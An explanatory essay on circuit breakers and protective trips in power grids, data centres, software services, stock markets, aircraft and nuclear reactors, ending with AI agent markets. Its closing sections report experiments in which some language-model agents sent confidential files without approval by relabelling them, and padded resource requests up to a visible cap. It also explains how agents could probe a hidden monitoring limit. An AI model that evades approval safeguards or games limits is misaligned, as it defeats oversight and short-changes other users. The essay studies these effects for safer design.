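Spanish rules allowed the 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV at times, while the usual European maximum is 420 kV. Plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. That left a gap of 5 kV at most, so some plants could disconnect just above a permitted voltage without breaking any rule.

Other plants disconnected earlier than the rules allowed. The panel found that some had set their trips below the required voltage, and that some tripped instantly, without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. These devices probably worked as set, but the settings were wrong. The Spanish government's investigation also concluded that some plants disconnected before the voltage reached the regulatory limits, Strategic Energy Europe reports.

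The first trip shows how this could happen. The 400 kV grid near Granada was at 417.9 kV when the transformer tripped, according to the panel's earlier factual report, as summarised in Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. That is within even the stricter European range. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) explains that fast changes on the 400 kV side caused overvoltage on the 220 kV side of such substations, which triggered their protection. Protection that measures voltage in one place can therefore disconnect a plant when the voltage elsewhere is normal. The first trip at Badajoz, by contrast, came at 435.4 kV, just above the lower of the two limits.

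Load shedding worked as designed but did not help. It responds to low frequency, the usual sign of too little generation, and by the time the frequency fell, the voltage had already disconnected the plants. EPRI adds that shedding can sometimes make an overvoltage worse, since fewer customers means more lightly loaded lines. (Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for EPRI's review, and it is more critical of how the grid was run than of how the plants behaved.)

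The panel named no single cause. Its simulations showed that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but more inertia from heavy spinning generators would not have kept Spain synchronized with Europe. The panel recommended correcting the trip settings and making the plants and the reactors respond to voltage automatically. With this continuous regulation, fewer protective devices would need to trip.

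ENTSO-E called the blackout the first of its kind in Europe. Twenty days later North Macedonia had a blackout that also began with overvoltage. Operators there had been running the grid above 420 kV, and ENTSO-E (2026) reports that all the transformers between the 400 kV and 110 kV networks tripped.

### Data centres that counted to three

A data centre that disconnects removes demand instead of supply, but this also disturbs the grid. At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line in Virginia. Many faults on overhead lines last only a moment, so the protection disconnects the line and then tries to reconnect it. This fault was permanent, and the protection tried to reconnect three times at each end of the line. The voltage nearby dipped six times in 82 seconds, for no more than 66 milliseconds each time.

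About 1,500 MW of data-centre load left the grid when data centres switched to their own backup supplies. The utilities' equipment had disconnected none of it, according to the *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* by NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid.

In many data centre designs, batteries power the site through a voltage dip and return it to the grid moments later. But some sites also counted the dips, and typically three within a minute switched the site to backup power until a person reconnected it. Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, calls this rule "3 strikes you're out". During the disturbance, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of load dropped off the grid at that moment and stayed off for hours.

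The rule is reasonable for a single building, because repeated dips may mean that worse is coming and the batteries cannot last long. It caused trouble because so many neighbours had chosen the same number. If there had been 100 sites of 15 MW each, with 20 sites set to leave at each count from three to seven, the third dip would have removed 300 MW and the fourth another 300 MW. The remaining 900 MW would have stayed on the grid, because no minute that evening contained more than four dips. Varied limits failed with the ten generators, but they work here because a data centre that leaves does not cause another dip for its neighbours.

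It can raise their voltage, though. The rise was mild in the 2024 event, peaking at 7% above normal before operators brought it down. On 22 July 2026 another 230 kV line in northern Virginia failed, and 2,970 MW of data centres disconnected. According to PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and all or part of 12 other states, this raised the voltage enough to make a second group of 1,099 MW disconnect. The net loss was about 3,800 MW, the largest such event in PJM's history. Operators restored the balance within nine minutes.

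The data centres' owners may not have noticed a problem. POWER points out that a mass transfer's effects on the grid do not appear as a fault in a data centre's own log. An owner who looks only at that log has no reason to change the settings.

### New rules for staying connected

Regulators are now writing ride-through requirements, which specify which disturbances equipment must stay connected through. Wind and solar plants had a similar problem earlier, and PJM approved voluntary guidelines for them in 2019.

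FERC (2026), the US energy regulator, ordered NERC on 16 July to file mandatory standards for computing loads by the end of the year. Walton (2026) reports in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the standards passed their final ballot in October. They would apply to sites of 50 MW or more that connect at 100 kV or above. NERC submitted its proposal in November, according to Patel (2026) in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*. One of the draft standards that NERC (2026) put out for comment in August covers how protection settings are coordinated, but PJM does not expect minimum ride-through requirements until a second phase in 2027.

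In the meantime, PJM (2026) filed its own plan on 16 November. It would require new computing sites of 50 MW or more to ride through voltage and frequency disturbances from 16 January 2027, and would give existing sites at least a year to comply. PJM says these requirements would have reduced the impact of the July event. It already serves about 10 GW of computing load and forecasts up to 30 GW more by 2030, so a shared setting could disconnect far more load in future.

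NERC warns that large loads could cause further problems if they reconnect to the grid without coordination, and recommends agreed limits on how fast they return. PJM still has to develop these limits.

### Circuit breakers in software

Programs that call other programs over a network use circuit breakers too. Michael Nygard, a software engineer, popularised the idea in the 2007 book *Release It!*. If a shop's website calls a separate payment service, for example, a breaker between them can be in one of three states:

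- **Closed:** calls go through, and the breaker counts how many fail.
- **Open:** after too many failures, say half of the last 20 calls, the breaker rejects every call immediately without contacting the payment service.
- **Half-open:** after a wait of perhaps 30 seconds, the breaker lets a few trial calls through. If they succeed it closes, and if they fail it opens again.

The breaker gives the payment service time to recover and also protects the website. Suppose the website can handle 200 requests at once and makes 50 payment calls a second, each of which normally takes a tenth of a second. Payments then occupy about five of the 200 slots. If the payment service hangs and the website waits 30 seconds for each answer, all 200 slots fill within four seconds, and even customers who are just browsing get errors. A breaker without a shorter timeout would open too late, because it would record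 its first failure after 30 seconds. If the website gives up on each call after one second, the breaker can open when about 50 slots are occupied.

A software circuit breaker can trip when most of a service is still working. If a payment service splits its customer data across ten databases and one fails, about a tenth of the calls fail. A breaker that opens at a 5% failure rate then blocks all calls, including the nine tenths that would have succeeded.

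A large website runs on many servers, each with its own breaker, and one failure of the payment service may open them all at once. If the breakers all wait the same length of time, they will test the service together and, if the tests succeed, close together. The service may answer the few trial calls but fail again under the full load. Engineers therefore vary the waits at random and let traffic return gradually. Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon, has warned that breakers are hard to test and can lengthen recovery, and he favours a limit on retries.

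### Overloads that outlast their cause

Retries can keep a service overloaded after the original fault has gone. Nathan Bronson and colleagues named this a metastable failure in 2021.

A service that can process 1,000 requests a second normally receives 800. Its callers give up on a request after one second and try again, up to three times. The service then freezes for ten seconds. Without retries, about 8,000 requests would be waiting when the freeze ended. The service would work through the queue with its spare capacity of 200 a second and answer on time again after about 35 seconds.

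With retries, the service never catches up. It processes requests in order, so it works on old ones whose callers have already timed out. Every new request waits too long and fails, and its caller retries it three times, which raises the traffic from 800 to 3,200 requests a second. The service runs at full capacity and answers no request in time, although the fault has gone and demand is no higher than before.

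If $\lambda$ is the normal rate of requests, $\mu$ the capacity and $r$ the number of retries, a service can get stuck in this way whenever

$$\frac{\mu}{1+r} < \lambda < \mu$$

When demand is between 250 and 1,000 requests a second, the service can be healthy or stuck, depending on its history, just as the battery's cooler could be on or off at the same temperature. To free a stuck service, operators have to reduce demand below 250 requests a second or stop the retries.

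Prevention is easier. If callers limit retries to a tenth of their normal traffic, the total never exceeds 880 requests a second, and the queue clears in about a minute. The service can also shed load, as a power grid does when it disconnects customers, by keeping its queue short and refusing any requests that don't fit. With at most 500 requests waiting, it answers each one it accepts within half a second, provided that refusing the others takes almost no processing.

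Huang, Magnusson and colleagues studied 22 such failures at 11 organisations in *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), and retries helped sustain more than half of them. Waymo's backlog of requests was a similar but milder case, because the power cut that started it was still going on.

### Amazon's outage of October 2025

The outage in Amazon's northern Virginia cloud region on 19 and 20 October 2025 involved both a metastable failure and mistaken trips. According to Amazon, two automated processes interfered with each other at 11:48 pm Pacific time on the 19th and erased the network address of DynamoDB, a database that many of Amazon's other services depend on. Engineers had restored the address by 2:25 am, but some services did not recover until the afternoon.

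One of the systems that relied on the database manages the physical servers on which customers run their virtual machines. It holds a lease on each server and renews it regularly, and a server without a lease cannot accept new virtual machines. Many leases expired while the database was unreachable. When it came back, the system tried to renew them all, but there were so many that the attempts timed out, and each timeout added more work to the queue. Amazon calls this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 am engineers began to limit incoming work and restart some of the machines, which cleared the queues, and by 5:28 am the system had recovered every lease.

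Health checks caused the next problem. They test whether a server is working, and a server that fails gets no more traffic. New virtual machines were now starting up, but the system that distributes network settings had a backlog, so some came into service before their settings arrived. Checks therefore failed on healthy equipment. The results alternated between failure and success, so Amazon's load balancers, which divide traffic among servers, kept removing capacity and putting it back.

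The alternating results also overloaded the health-check system. Its checks ran late, and the delays triggered an automatic failover that took more working capacity out of service. For some customers, the remaining servers could not carry the traffic, and users got connection errors. Engineers switched off the automatic failover at 9:36 am. The working capacity returned and the errors stopped. Engineers switched the failover back on at 2:09 pm.

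Amazon said it would limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. This limit can help even when the checks are right. If the ten generators were instead servers that crash above a load of 12, and two had failed, removing both would leave the other eight carrying 12.5 each, and they would crash. Removing only one would spread the traffic over nine servers at 11.1 each. The ninth of the requests sent to the remaining broken server would be lost, which in effect sheds enough load for the eight working servers to survive.

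### Protecting each part at the expense of the whole

A limit of that kind would be dangerous for a real generator, because overload can destroy it. The main argument for trips, even when they spread an outage, is that they protect equipment. A grid that loses power with its equipment intact can restart within a day or so, whereas a large transformer can take more than a year to replace.

The Iberian blackout gives the argument some support. Spain's transmission grid was fully back by about 4 am, less than 16 hours after the collapse, which would hardly have been possible if the overvoltage had destroyed many transformers. The trips on the lines to France also confined the damage, leaving the rest of Europe almost unaffected. This helped the recovery, because attempts to restart several Spanish regions from their own power stations failed and operators had to bring in power from neighbouring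 areas that were already running.

But the argument justifies only trips that happen close to the point of harm. It does not cover plants that disconnected before the voltage reached the level they were required to withstand, since equipment that meets the requirement should have survived a little longer. Nor does it justify a data centre staying off the grid for hours after dips that together lasted about a third of a second. The argument is weakest for servers, which usually need only a restart after an overload.

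Owners also have a reason to set their trips too cautiously. Suppose, with invented figures, that staying connected during a voltage spike carries a 1% chance of £10 million of damage to a plant, and that disconnecting adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a blackout that costs the country £1 billion. The expected loss is £100,000 if the plant stays connected and £1 million if it disconnects. The owner bears all of the first loss but very little of the second, so it does better by disconnecting. Voluntary settings may therefore fall short even when every owner understands the risk. This is also a reason to back a mandatory rule with routine checks of the settings. The Iberian panel recommended such checks after any unexpected trip, even one that causes no outage.

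## How do people and software behave when they can see a limit coming?

A rule that stops trading at a loss of 7% may make a stock market fall faster, because traders, unlike a battery set to disconnect at 55 °C, know the limit and can act before it is reached.

Many stock exchanges have such a limit, called a market-wide circuit breaker. When a share index falls by a set percentage from the previous day's close, the exchange halts trading in all shares for a few minutes or for the rest of the day. The United States introduced circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987 to give investors time to gather information instead of selling in a panic. Under the present US rule, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 index halts trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% halts it for the rest of the day (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*).

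### The magnet effect

Suppose the market is down 6% and a trader has to sell some shares by tomorrow morning to repay a loan. Selling now would bring in £5,000 less than the trader hopes to get later in the day. Missing the payment because of a halt would cost £50,000. Selling now is the better choice once the chance of a long halt exceeds 10%. But the sale pushes the price down a little, which makes a halt more likely. Another trader who would have waited now sells too. This pull of the price towards the limit is called the magnet effect.

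Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, showed in a theoretical model that a breaker can perversely make prices more variable and price movements larger, because traders who might lose the chance to trade later do so earlier than they otherwise would. When two linked markets halt together, some traders in the model move from the main market to the smaller one. Prices in the smaller market become more variable, while the main market becomes calmer but harder to trade in, so a regulator who watched only the main market might think the breaker was working.

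Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a more detailed model with two kinds of investor, who disagree about how fast share values will grow. The optimists borrow money to buy shares. While the market is open, they can stay solvent by selling if the price falls. During a halt they can't sell, and a further fall could leave them owing more than they own. They therefore have to sell shares to pay off their loans before trading stops. The pessimists have to buy those shares, so the price at the limit depends entirely on what the pessimists think the shares are worth, however little of the market's wealth they own.

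In the worked case, the optimists own 90% of the wealth, the pessimists value shares about 2% lower, and the market closes for the day after a 5% fall. Ordinary news moves the value of shares by about 3% a day. Without a circuit breaker, volatility peaks at 3.2%. With one, volatility at the limit reaches 6% a quarter of the way through the day and 4.5% three quarters of the way through. The effect is weaker late in the day because a halt would lock investors in for less time.

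The breaker has some benefits in the model. When the investors' disagreement varies with the news, the breaker makes price swings of more than 6% in a day rarer, though swings of 4.5 to 6% become more common. But a regulator who counts how often past prices would have crossed a proposed limit will underestimate how often the breaker will trip, because the limit changes how people trade.

These results depend on the model's assumptions. If the economy contains plenty of safe bonds and the optimists are rich enough, they can hold all the shares without borrowing, and a breaker can then raise prices and reduce volatility. The model also leaves out panic and missing information, the two main reasons for having a breaker. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, study one of these, a run in which investors sell because they expect others to sell. The Dark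 Side paper concludes that a breaker can leave investors better or worse off, depending on whether they trade mainly to share risk or to speculate irrationally. Hao Xing joined the other three authors for the published version, and Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023) quotes the abstract of an earlier draft.

### China's four-day breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016, after a turbulent year for its shares. If the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, rose or fell by 5%, trading stopped for 15 minutes. A 7% move stopped trading for the rest of the day. The breaker tripped at both limits on its first day and again three days later. The times below come from HKEX's *Notification on Circuit Breaker Announcement* (2016) and three further notices by HKEX, which runs Hong Kong's stock exchange.

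| | 4 January | 7 January |
|---|---|---|
| Index reaches the 5% limit | 13:12 | 09:42 |
| Trading resumes | 13:27 | 09:57 |
| Index reaches 7%, market closes | 13:33 | 09:58 |

On 7 January the market traded for about 14 minutes in all, compared with four hours on a normal day.

The limits were too close together for the pause to do its job. Even if nobody feared a halt, ordinary price movements would often have carried the index from 5% to 7%. For a price that moves at random with daily volatility $\sigma$, the chance of falling another $x$ percentage points in the remaining fraction $\tau$ of the trading day is roughly

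$$P = 2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{x}{\sigma\sqrt{\tau}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With half the day left, that gives:

| Gap between limits | Volatility of 3% a day | Volatility of 6% a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points (China, from 5% to 7%) | 35% | 64% |
| 6 points (US, from 7% to 13%) | 0.5% | 16% |

If fear of a trading halt doubles volatility, as it does in the Chen model, then once the Chinese circuit breaker has paused trading, it is more likely than not to close the market.

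The true gap was even smaller because trading did not stop immediately. The Shanghai exchange said that computing the index and halting the trading system both took time (announcement reported by 唐, 2016). On 7 January, the last trades before the pause came at 9:43:02, when the index was already down 5.38%, only 1.62 percentage points from the next limit. The battery trip described earlier needed a margin for the same kind of delay.

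The United States had once made nearly the same mistake. Chen, Petukhov and Wang recount that on 27 October 1997 its circuit breaker halted trading for half an hour after the Dow Jones index had lost 350 points, or 4.54%. The market hit the next limit, a loss of 550 points or about 7.1%, 24 minutes after reopening. Regulators then replaced the point limits with wider percentage limits.

The China Securities Regulatory Commission at first defended its circuit breaker, saying on 5 January that the halt had helped investors to cool off (Science and Technology Daily, *证监会发声明回应大股东减持、熔断机制*, 2016). Two days later it suspended the rule. It now said that a "magnet effect" had led investors to sell as the index neared the limits, though the breaker was "not the main reason" for the slump (Shanghai Daily, *Regulator dumps circuit breaker*). Analysts and investors thought the limits were too low and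 too close together, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016). *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2024), which examines prices, volatility and traders' behaviour on the two days, also judges the breaker negatively.

The regulator was probably right that the breaker didn't start the slump. China's currency had just weakened sharply, and a six-month ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. Shanghai's main index had lost about 12% when the breaker was suspended, and it lost roughly as much again by the end of January.

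The evidence for a rush near the limit is also less clear than the speed of the fall suggests. A UBS analyst quoted by the news site 鉅亨網 (2016) noted that 11% of the day's turnover in CSI 300 shares on 4 January came in the last six minutes. That is about two and a half times the average pace. But traders could place orders during the pause, and the exchange matched them in an auction when trading resumed. Averaged over the 21 minutes from the start of the pause, turnover was well below the day's average pace. Some of the apparent rush may have been ordinary trading delayed by the pause.

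### Five seconds in 2010, four halts in 2020

On 6 May 2010 a short pause in trading seems to have worked very well. A large automated sale of S&P 500 futures (contracts to buy or sell the index at a later date) met too few buyers, and the price fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. At 2:45:28 pm an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

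The safeguard tripped because the orders already waiting, many of them instructions to sell automatically if the price fell further, would have set off a chain of sales. It did not depend on a fixed loss for the day, so traders had no published price level to race towards. A five-second halt also traps hardly anyone in a position. But the halt protected only the futures. Individual shares kept trading, and some sold for a cent before most prices recovered at around 3 pm.

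In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the US circuit breaker halted the whole stock market on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. Each halt came at the 7% limit, and none of those days reached the 13% limit. After a 15-minute pause, the market could trade for the rest of the day, unlike the market in China.

But the halts are weak evidence about the magnet effect. On the first three days, the market opened sharply lower after bad news overnight and tripped the breaker within about six minutes, so traders had hardly any time to rush to sell. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later judged that the halts had calmed the market. Chen told Vereckey that there were "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index neared the limit, and that the market would probably have been fine without the halts. Nobody can check either judgement by rerunning those days without a breaker.

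European exchanges have no market-wide breaker and instead pause trading in individual shares for a few minutes. Croft (2020), in *频频熔断,各国熔断机制有何不同*, reports that Italy's main index fell 17% in one day that month without a general halt.

The S&P 500 fell 6% on 4 April 2025, after the United States announced new tariffs, and came within about one percentage point of the limit. Three days later, Japan's exchange briefly halted trading in Nikkei index futures, and South Korea's exchange suspended computer-driven sell orders for five minutes. The S&P 500's near miss shows that if a limit does pull prices toward it, the pull isn't always strong enough to cause a halt.

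### Does the effect show up in market data?

Market-wide halts are too rare for a statistical test, so Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, used S&P 500 futures data from 2013 to 2020 to measure how trading changes as the market gets closer to one. As the market neared the limit, volatility rose at an accelerating rate, trading became heavier, and large downward moves became more likely, as the model predicts. But a market close to its limit has also just fallen a long way. Steep falls themselves bring heavy, volatile trading, so some of this pattern would probably appear without a circuit breaker.

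*Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) found the opposite in 3,271 trading interruptions on two large European exchanges. Trading and volatility gradually declined as the price approached the limit, and falling prices began to recover. This happened whether the exchange published its limits or kept them secret.

Two studies of China's limits on single shares tend to support Clapham's result. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports a calming effect, though it calls earlier findings contradictory. It also describes a study of the Tehran exchange in which institutional investors contributed more to a magnet effect than other investors. A Chinese study of share prices in 2015, *从我国股市磁吸效应看熔断机制的适用性*, finds no general magnet effect, but it does find that a falling index strengthened the pull on individual shares, especially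 those of large companies. It recommends that regulators try a market-wide circuit breaker for falls.

These results may be more consistent than they seem. In the Chen model, investors fear being unable to sell for a long time. A European interruption lasts a few minutes and affects one share, so a worried investor can wait or sell something else. On the morning of 7 January 2016, an investor in China risked having to hold every share until the next day. One would therefore expect a strong magnet effect in China and a weak one in Europe, even if traders in both places reason the same way.

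### Circuit breakers for economies of AI agents

Software agents that trade services with one another could also set off a rush. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that general intelligence may first emerge from many specialised agents working together. They propose that such agents trade in a controlled market with automatic circuit breakers.

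The breaker's triggers could include a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of the resources, or a burst of newly created tools. The response would start with higher fees or a limit on requests from the fastest agents. At its strongest, it would pause all non-essential activity across the market. Full operation would resume only after someone had identified the kind of problem and, if necessary, contained it.

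The paper gives no numerical limits and doesn't test the design. In this invented example, the breaker pauses everyone for ten minutes if requests reach 1,000 a minute. Ten agents normally make 80 requests a minute each, or 800 in total. Five of them work to deadlines, and when they detect rising traffic, each brings forward 40 requests. The total reaches 1,000 and the breaker trips, although the agents have no more work than before. A pause with no fixed end makes this worse, because an agent can't rule out missing its deadline. The software circuit breakers in the previous section avoid that uncertainty by testing the service again after a set wait.

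Tomašev and colleagues would withhold the details of the monitoring from agents so that the agents can't exploit them. Those details may not stay secret. If the hidden limit is one of 1,000 possible values, an agent can find it in about ten attempts by trying the middle of the remaining range each time. Mild responses make these attempts cheaper, since a wrong guess only leads to a higher fee. Copies of one model could also share what they learned. The market's operators would have to change the limit often or treat probing as a reason to act.

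### Agents that can see the cap

In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026), Abdullah X reports an August 2026 test of whether language models behave differently when they can see a limit. Four agents shared 100 units of computing capacity. Each saw what all four tasks needed and made one request. If the requests added up to more than 100, every agent got a proportional share. The system reduced any request above 30 to 30. The agents could see this cap in some runs but not in others, and it worked the same way in both.

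The table shows how often an agent that needed less than 30 units asked for exactly 30. Some agents aimed to maximise their own result, and others the total for all four.

| What the agents were told | Own result | Total for all four |
|---|---|---|
| Not the value of the cap | 0 of 256 | 2 of 256 |
| The value of the cap | 7 of 256 | 16 of 256 |
| The value, and to request only what the task needs | 0 of 256 | 0 of 256 |

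Seeing the number made a few agents ask for more than they needed. This padding can leave other agents short. If one agent needs 27 units and the other three need 24 each, honest requests add up to 99 and everyone gets enough. If the other three ask for 30 each, the agent that honestly asks for 27 gets only 23.

The effect was small, at most about one request in 16, and one sentence of instruction removed it. The agents seem to have treated 30 as a suggested amount, much as people's estimates drift towards a number they have just seen. This isn't a magnet effect, because the experiment lasted one round and nothing could shut down, so the agents had no reason to rush. Stronger agents may behave differently, since the four models tested, which included GPT-4.1 Mini and DeepSeek V3.2, were well behind the best models of late 2026.

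In another of Abdullah X's experiments, some agents got around a rule when they knew how it worked. Each agent had a confidential file that it was not allowed to send to an outside specialist without approval. One version of the safeguard checked the file's current label, and the instructions told the agent this. In 96 runs where the agent could wrongly change the label by converting or relabelling the file, the file was sent without approval 22 times. DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 18 of these, and two of the four models never did it. Another version checked where the file had come from and whether anyone had really approved the transfer. The agents also knew how this version worked, but the file was never sent without approval.

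Abdullah X did not test a safeguard whose workings were hidden from the agents, so the experiment can't show how much disclosure helped them. It does show that a disclosed rule can still work if the agents can't alter what it measures. A stock index doesn't meet this condition, because traders move it whenever they buy or sell.

### Published, hidden and graduated limits

| Type of limit | Cost in predictability | Cost in fairness |
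|---|---|---|
| Published and fixed | People can plan for it, but also rush to beat it | The fastest get out and the slowest are locked in |
| Hidden | Nobody can plan for it | Those who can probe it or have inside knowledge gain |
| Random within a published range | People know the range but not the exact limit | Two identical days may end differently |
| Graduated | Small steps are easy to plan for, but the total effect is harder to foresee | Fees weigh most on those with least money |

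A published limit is easy to check and challenge, which matters when a halt can seriously harm someone. But publishing it may cause a rush to act before it is reached, and Winkelmann (2025), who studied S&P 500 futures, warns that simple, transparent rules also stop prices from reflecting news as it arrives.

Hiding the limit gives up these advantages for an uncertain gain. Clapham found no magnet effect with either kind of limit, so secrecy made no visible difference on the European exchanges. Leaving the decision to officials has a similar fairness problem. In *Why can't I trade?*, Zechman found that US exchanges' discretionary halts in individual shares reflected the preferences of the exchanges' constituents as well as the stated aims.

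*The ex ante effects of trade halting rules on informed trading strategies* (Subrahmanyam, 1997) presents a model in which well-informed traders trade less to avoid triggering a halt, which raises costs for the small investors the halt is meant to protect. Making the halt less predictable reduces the problem. As a compromise, an exchange could draw each day's limit at random between 6% and 8% and publish the draw afterwards so that anyone could check it.

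Changing what the breaker measures may help more. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds in theory that a halt triggered by volatility instead of price weakens the magnet effect. Chen also recommends that regulators look for direct signs of disorderly trading, and set any price limit further out in markets that are naturally more volatile. The five-second pause of 2010 was close to this approach because it was triggered by the danger of a chain of sales.

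Graduated limits remove the sudden loss of access that people rush to avoid. In the example with ten agents, the operator could raise the fee for each request once traffic passed 850 a minute. Agents that could wait would do so, and those with deadlines would pay. In a comparison that Abdullah X made after the main analysis, GPT-4.1 Mini agents working for the total result used the shared capacity with 97% efficiency when heavy demand raised the price, compared with 96% under a hidden cap, 90% under a visible cap and 83% with no cap. This was one model in a small artificial task, so it is only weak evidence that prices may work better than fixed caps.

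Fees favour agents with rich owners. Giving every agent the same free allowance would be fairer, but an owner could get more by registering more agents. Each owner would have to get a single allowance instead, which is possible only if the market can tell who owns each agent. Tomašev and colleagues would require every agent, including those created by other agents, to have a verified link to a legal owner before it could enter the market.

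## When is stopping unsafe?

How safe it is to stop a system depends on the condition it is left in. A stock exchange can close for the afternoon and reopen the next morning, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. Some systems can't easily reach a safe condition, and a few become more dangerous while they are shutting down.

### Systems that must keep working

Early Boeing 787s had a protective shutdown that was reasonable for a single generator but dangerous for the aircraft. Each of the four main generators had a control unit with a software counter that overflowed after 248 days of continuous power. The unit then went into "failsafe mode" and its generator stopped supplying power. According to an order in the Federal Register (2015), if all four units had started together, they would enter this mode at the same time, and the aircraft would lose all its alternating-current power "regardless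 of flight phase".

Having four generators normally protects against the failure of one, but these could all fail together because they ran the same software from the same starting time. Starting the units a day apart would have spread the failures over four days. Boeing found the fault in laboratory tests, and the US regulator, the FAA, ordered airlines to switch the aircraft's power off completely at least every 120 days. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) later replaced this routine with new software.

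| System | If it simply loses power | Safe state | Needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room heater | The room cools slowly | Off | Nothing |
| Crane holding a load | The load may fall | Load held still, then lowered | A brake that grips without power |
| Nuclear reactor | The fuel still produces heat | Chain reaction stopped, fuel cooled | Control rods, then cooling for days |
| Aircraft in flight | The pilots may lose control | Parked | Power and controls until landing |
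| AI agent moving money | A payment may be half finished | Every payment completed or reversed | A record of what the agent has sent |

Under European Union rules, lifting machinery such as a crane must not let its load fall or creep dangerously when the power fails or the operator stops the machine.

A trip therefore needs a safe state that the system can reach from wherever it happens to be, and enough time to get there. If $t_d$ is the time it takes to detect the danger, $t_s$ the time it takes to reach the safe state, and $t_h$ the time from the start of the danger until harm occurs, then

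$$t_d + t_s < t_h$$

A crane's brake acts in a fraction of a second, but an airliner over an ocean may be three hours from a runway, so any protective device on board has to leave enough equipment running for the aircraft to get there.

The designer also needs a rule for restarting. On most machines, releasing the emergency stop button only lets an operator restart the machine, after checking that nobody is inside. A robotaxi that has stopped in a junction needs a similar rule, because it can't stay there.

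### The emergency shutdown at Chernobyl

Operators stop a nuclear reactor quickly by inserting rods that absorb neutrons, which ends the chain reaction. At Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, inserting the rods probably increased the power in part of the core first. The operators were testing whether a turbine that was slowing down could power the cooling pumps until emergency generators started. The test was about stopping safely, because a reactor's fuel still needs cooling just after the chain reaction ends, when it produces about 6% of its full-power heat.

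*The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992), the revised account by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, explains how the design of the rods could have this effect. The core was 7 metres high, and the rods moved in channels filled with water, which also absorbs some neutrons. Most rods had a length of graphite hanging below their absorbing part, and graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water. When a rod was fully withdrawn, its graphite sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below.

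When such a rod started to move down, its absorbing part entered the top of the core and weakened the reaction there. At the bottom, the graphite displaced water, so fewer neutrons were absorbed and the reaction grew stronger. Engineers call this a positive scram (a scram is an emergency shutdown). Full insertion took 18 seconds, an average of about 0.4 metres a second. At that speed, the graphite took about three seconds to displace the lowest 1.25 metres of water.

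This effect depended on the state of the reactor, and that night the conditions were close to the worst possible:

- The operators had withdrawn almost all the rods completely, so many of them added reactivity at the bottom at once.
- Xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, had built up in the middle of the core. The top and bottom halves were reacting almost independently, so weakening the reaction at the top did little to restrain the bottom.
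- The cooling water was close to boiling when it entered the core from below. Steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so extra power made more steam, which raised the power further.

The separation of the two halves mattered because total power could rise even if the rods weakened one half by the same factor as they strengthened the other. In an invented example, each half starts at 100 megawatts (MW), and the moving rods halve power in the upper half every second while doubling it in the lower half. After three seconds, the upper half produces 12.5 MW and the lower half 800 MW, so the total has more than quadrupled.

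The test began at about 200 MW. According to Nuclear Engineering International, operators pressed the shutdown button at 1:23:40 am, and three seconds later the first alarms signalled a runaway rise in power, which was by then above 530 MW. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events*, bursting fuel channels lifted the plate above the core and jammed the rods about halfway down.

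Nobody knows for certain what started the surge. Boiling may have increased as the pumps slowed, a pump may have failed, or a fuel channel may have burst. The IAEA calls the insertion of the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor", but adds that the exact trigger hardly matters, because the flaw could have caused the accident and engineers already knew about it. They had discovered it in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief design engineer told the other plants and promised changes but made none, apparently because many people thought the dangerous conditions would never arise.

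An earlier shutdown might not have helped either. The operators had blocked an automatic shutdown that would have acted when the turbine stopped. The same advisers thought in 1986 that it would have saved the reactor, but concluded in 1992 that it might well have destroyed the reactor slightly sooner, because it would have inserted the same rods from the same positions.

The reactor needed protection that acted before it entered a state from which it couldn't stop safely, much as a fallback controller has to take over while it can still recover. The rod margin was already available as a suitable measure. The operators were supposed to keep it at the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core, but the computer needed 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it, and a low value didn't trigger a shutdown. They thought the rule was only for balancing the power across the core. The advisers also criticised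 the operators for changing the test procedure on the spot when they couldn't reach the planned power. After the accident, Soviet engineers added fixed absorbers to similar reactors, made the shutdown faster and displayed the margin in the control room.

### What a stop command leaves behind

An AI agent that only answers questions is safe when it is off. An agent that sends messages, moves money or changes databases can leave behind actions that have already taken effect, half-finished tasks, and actions that it may repeat when it resumes. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's state from the state of the world. An operator can always return the agent to an earlier point by deleting its recent history, but this doesn't unsend an email the agent has sent.

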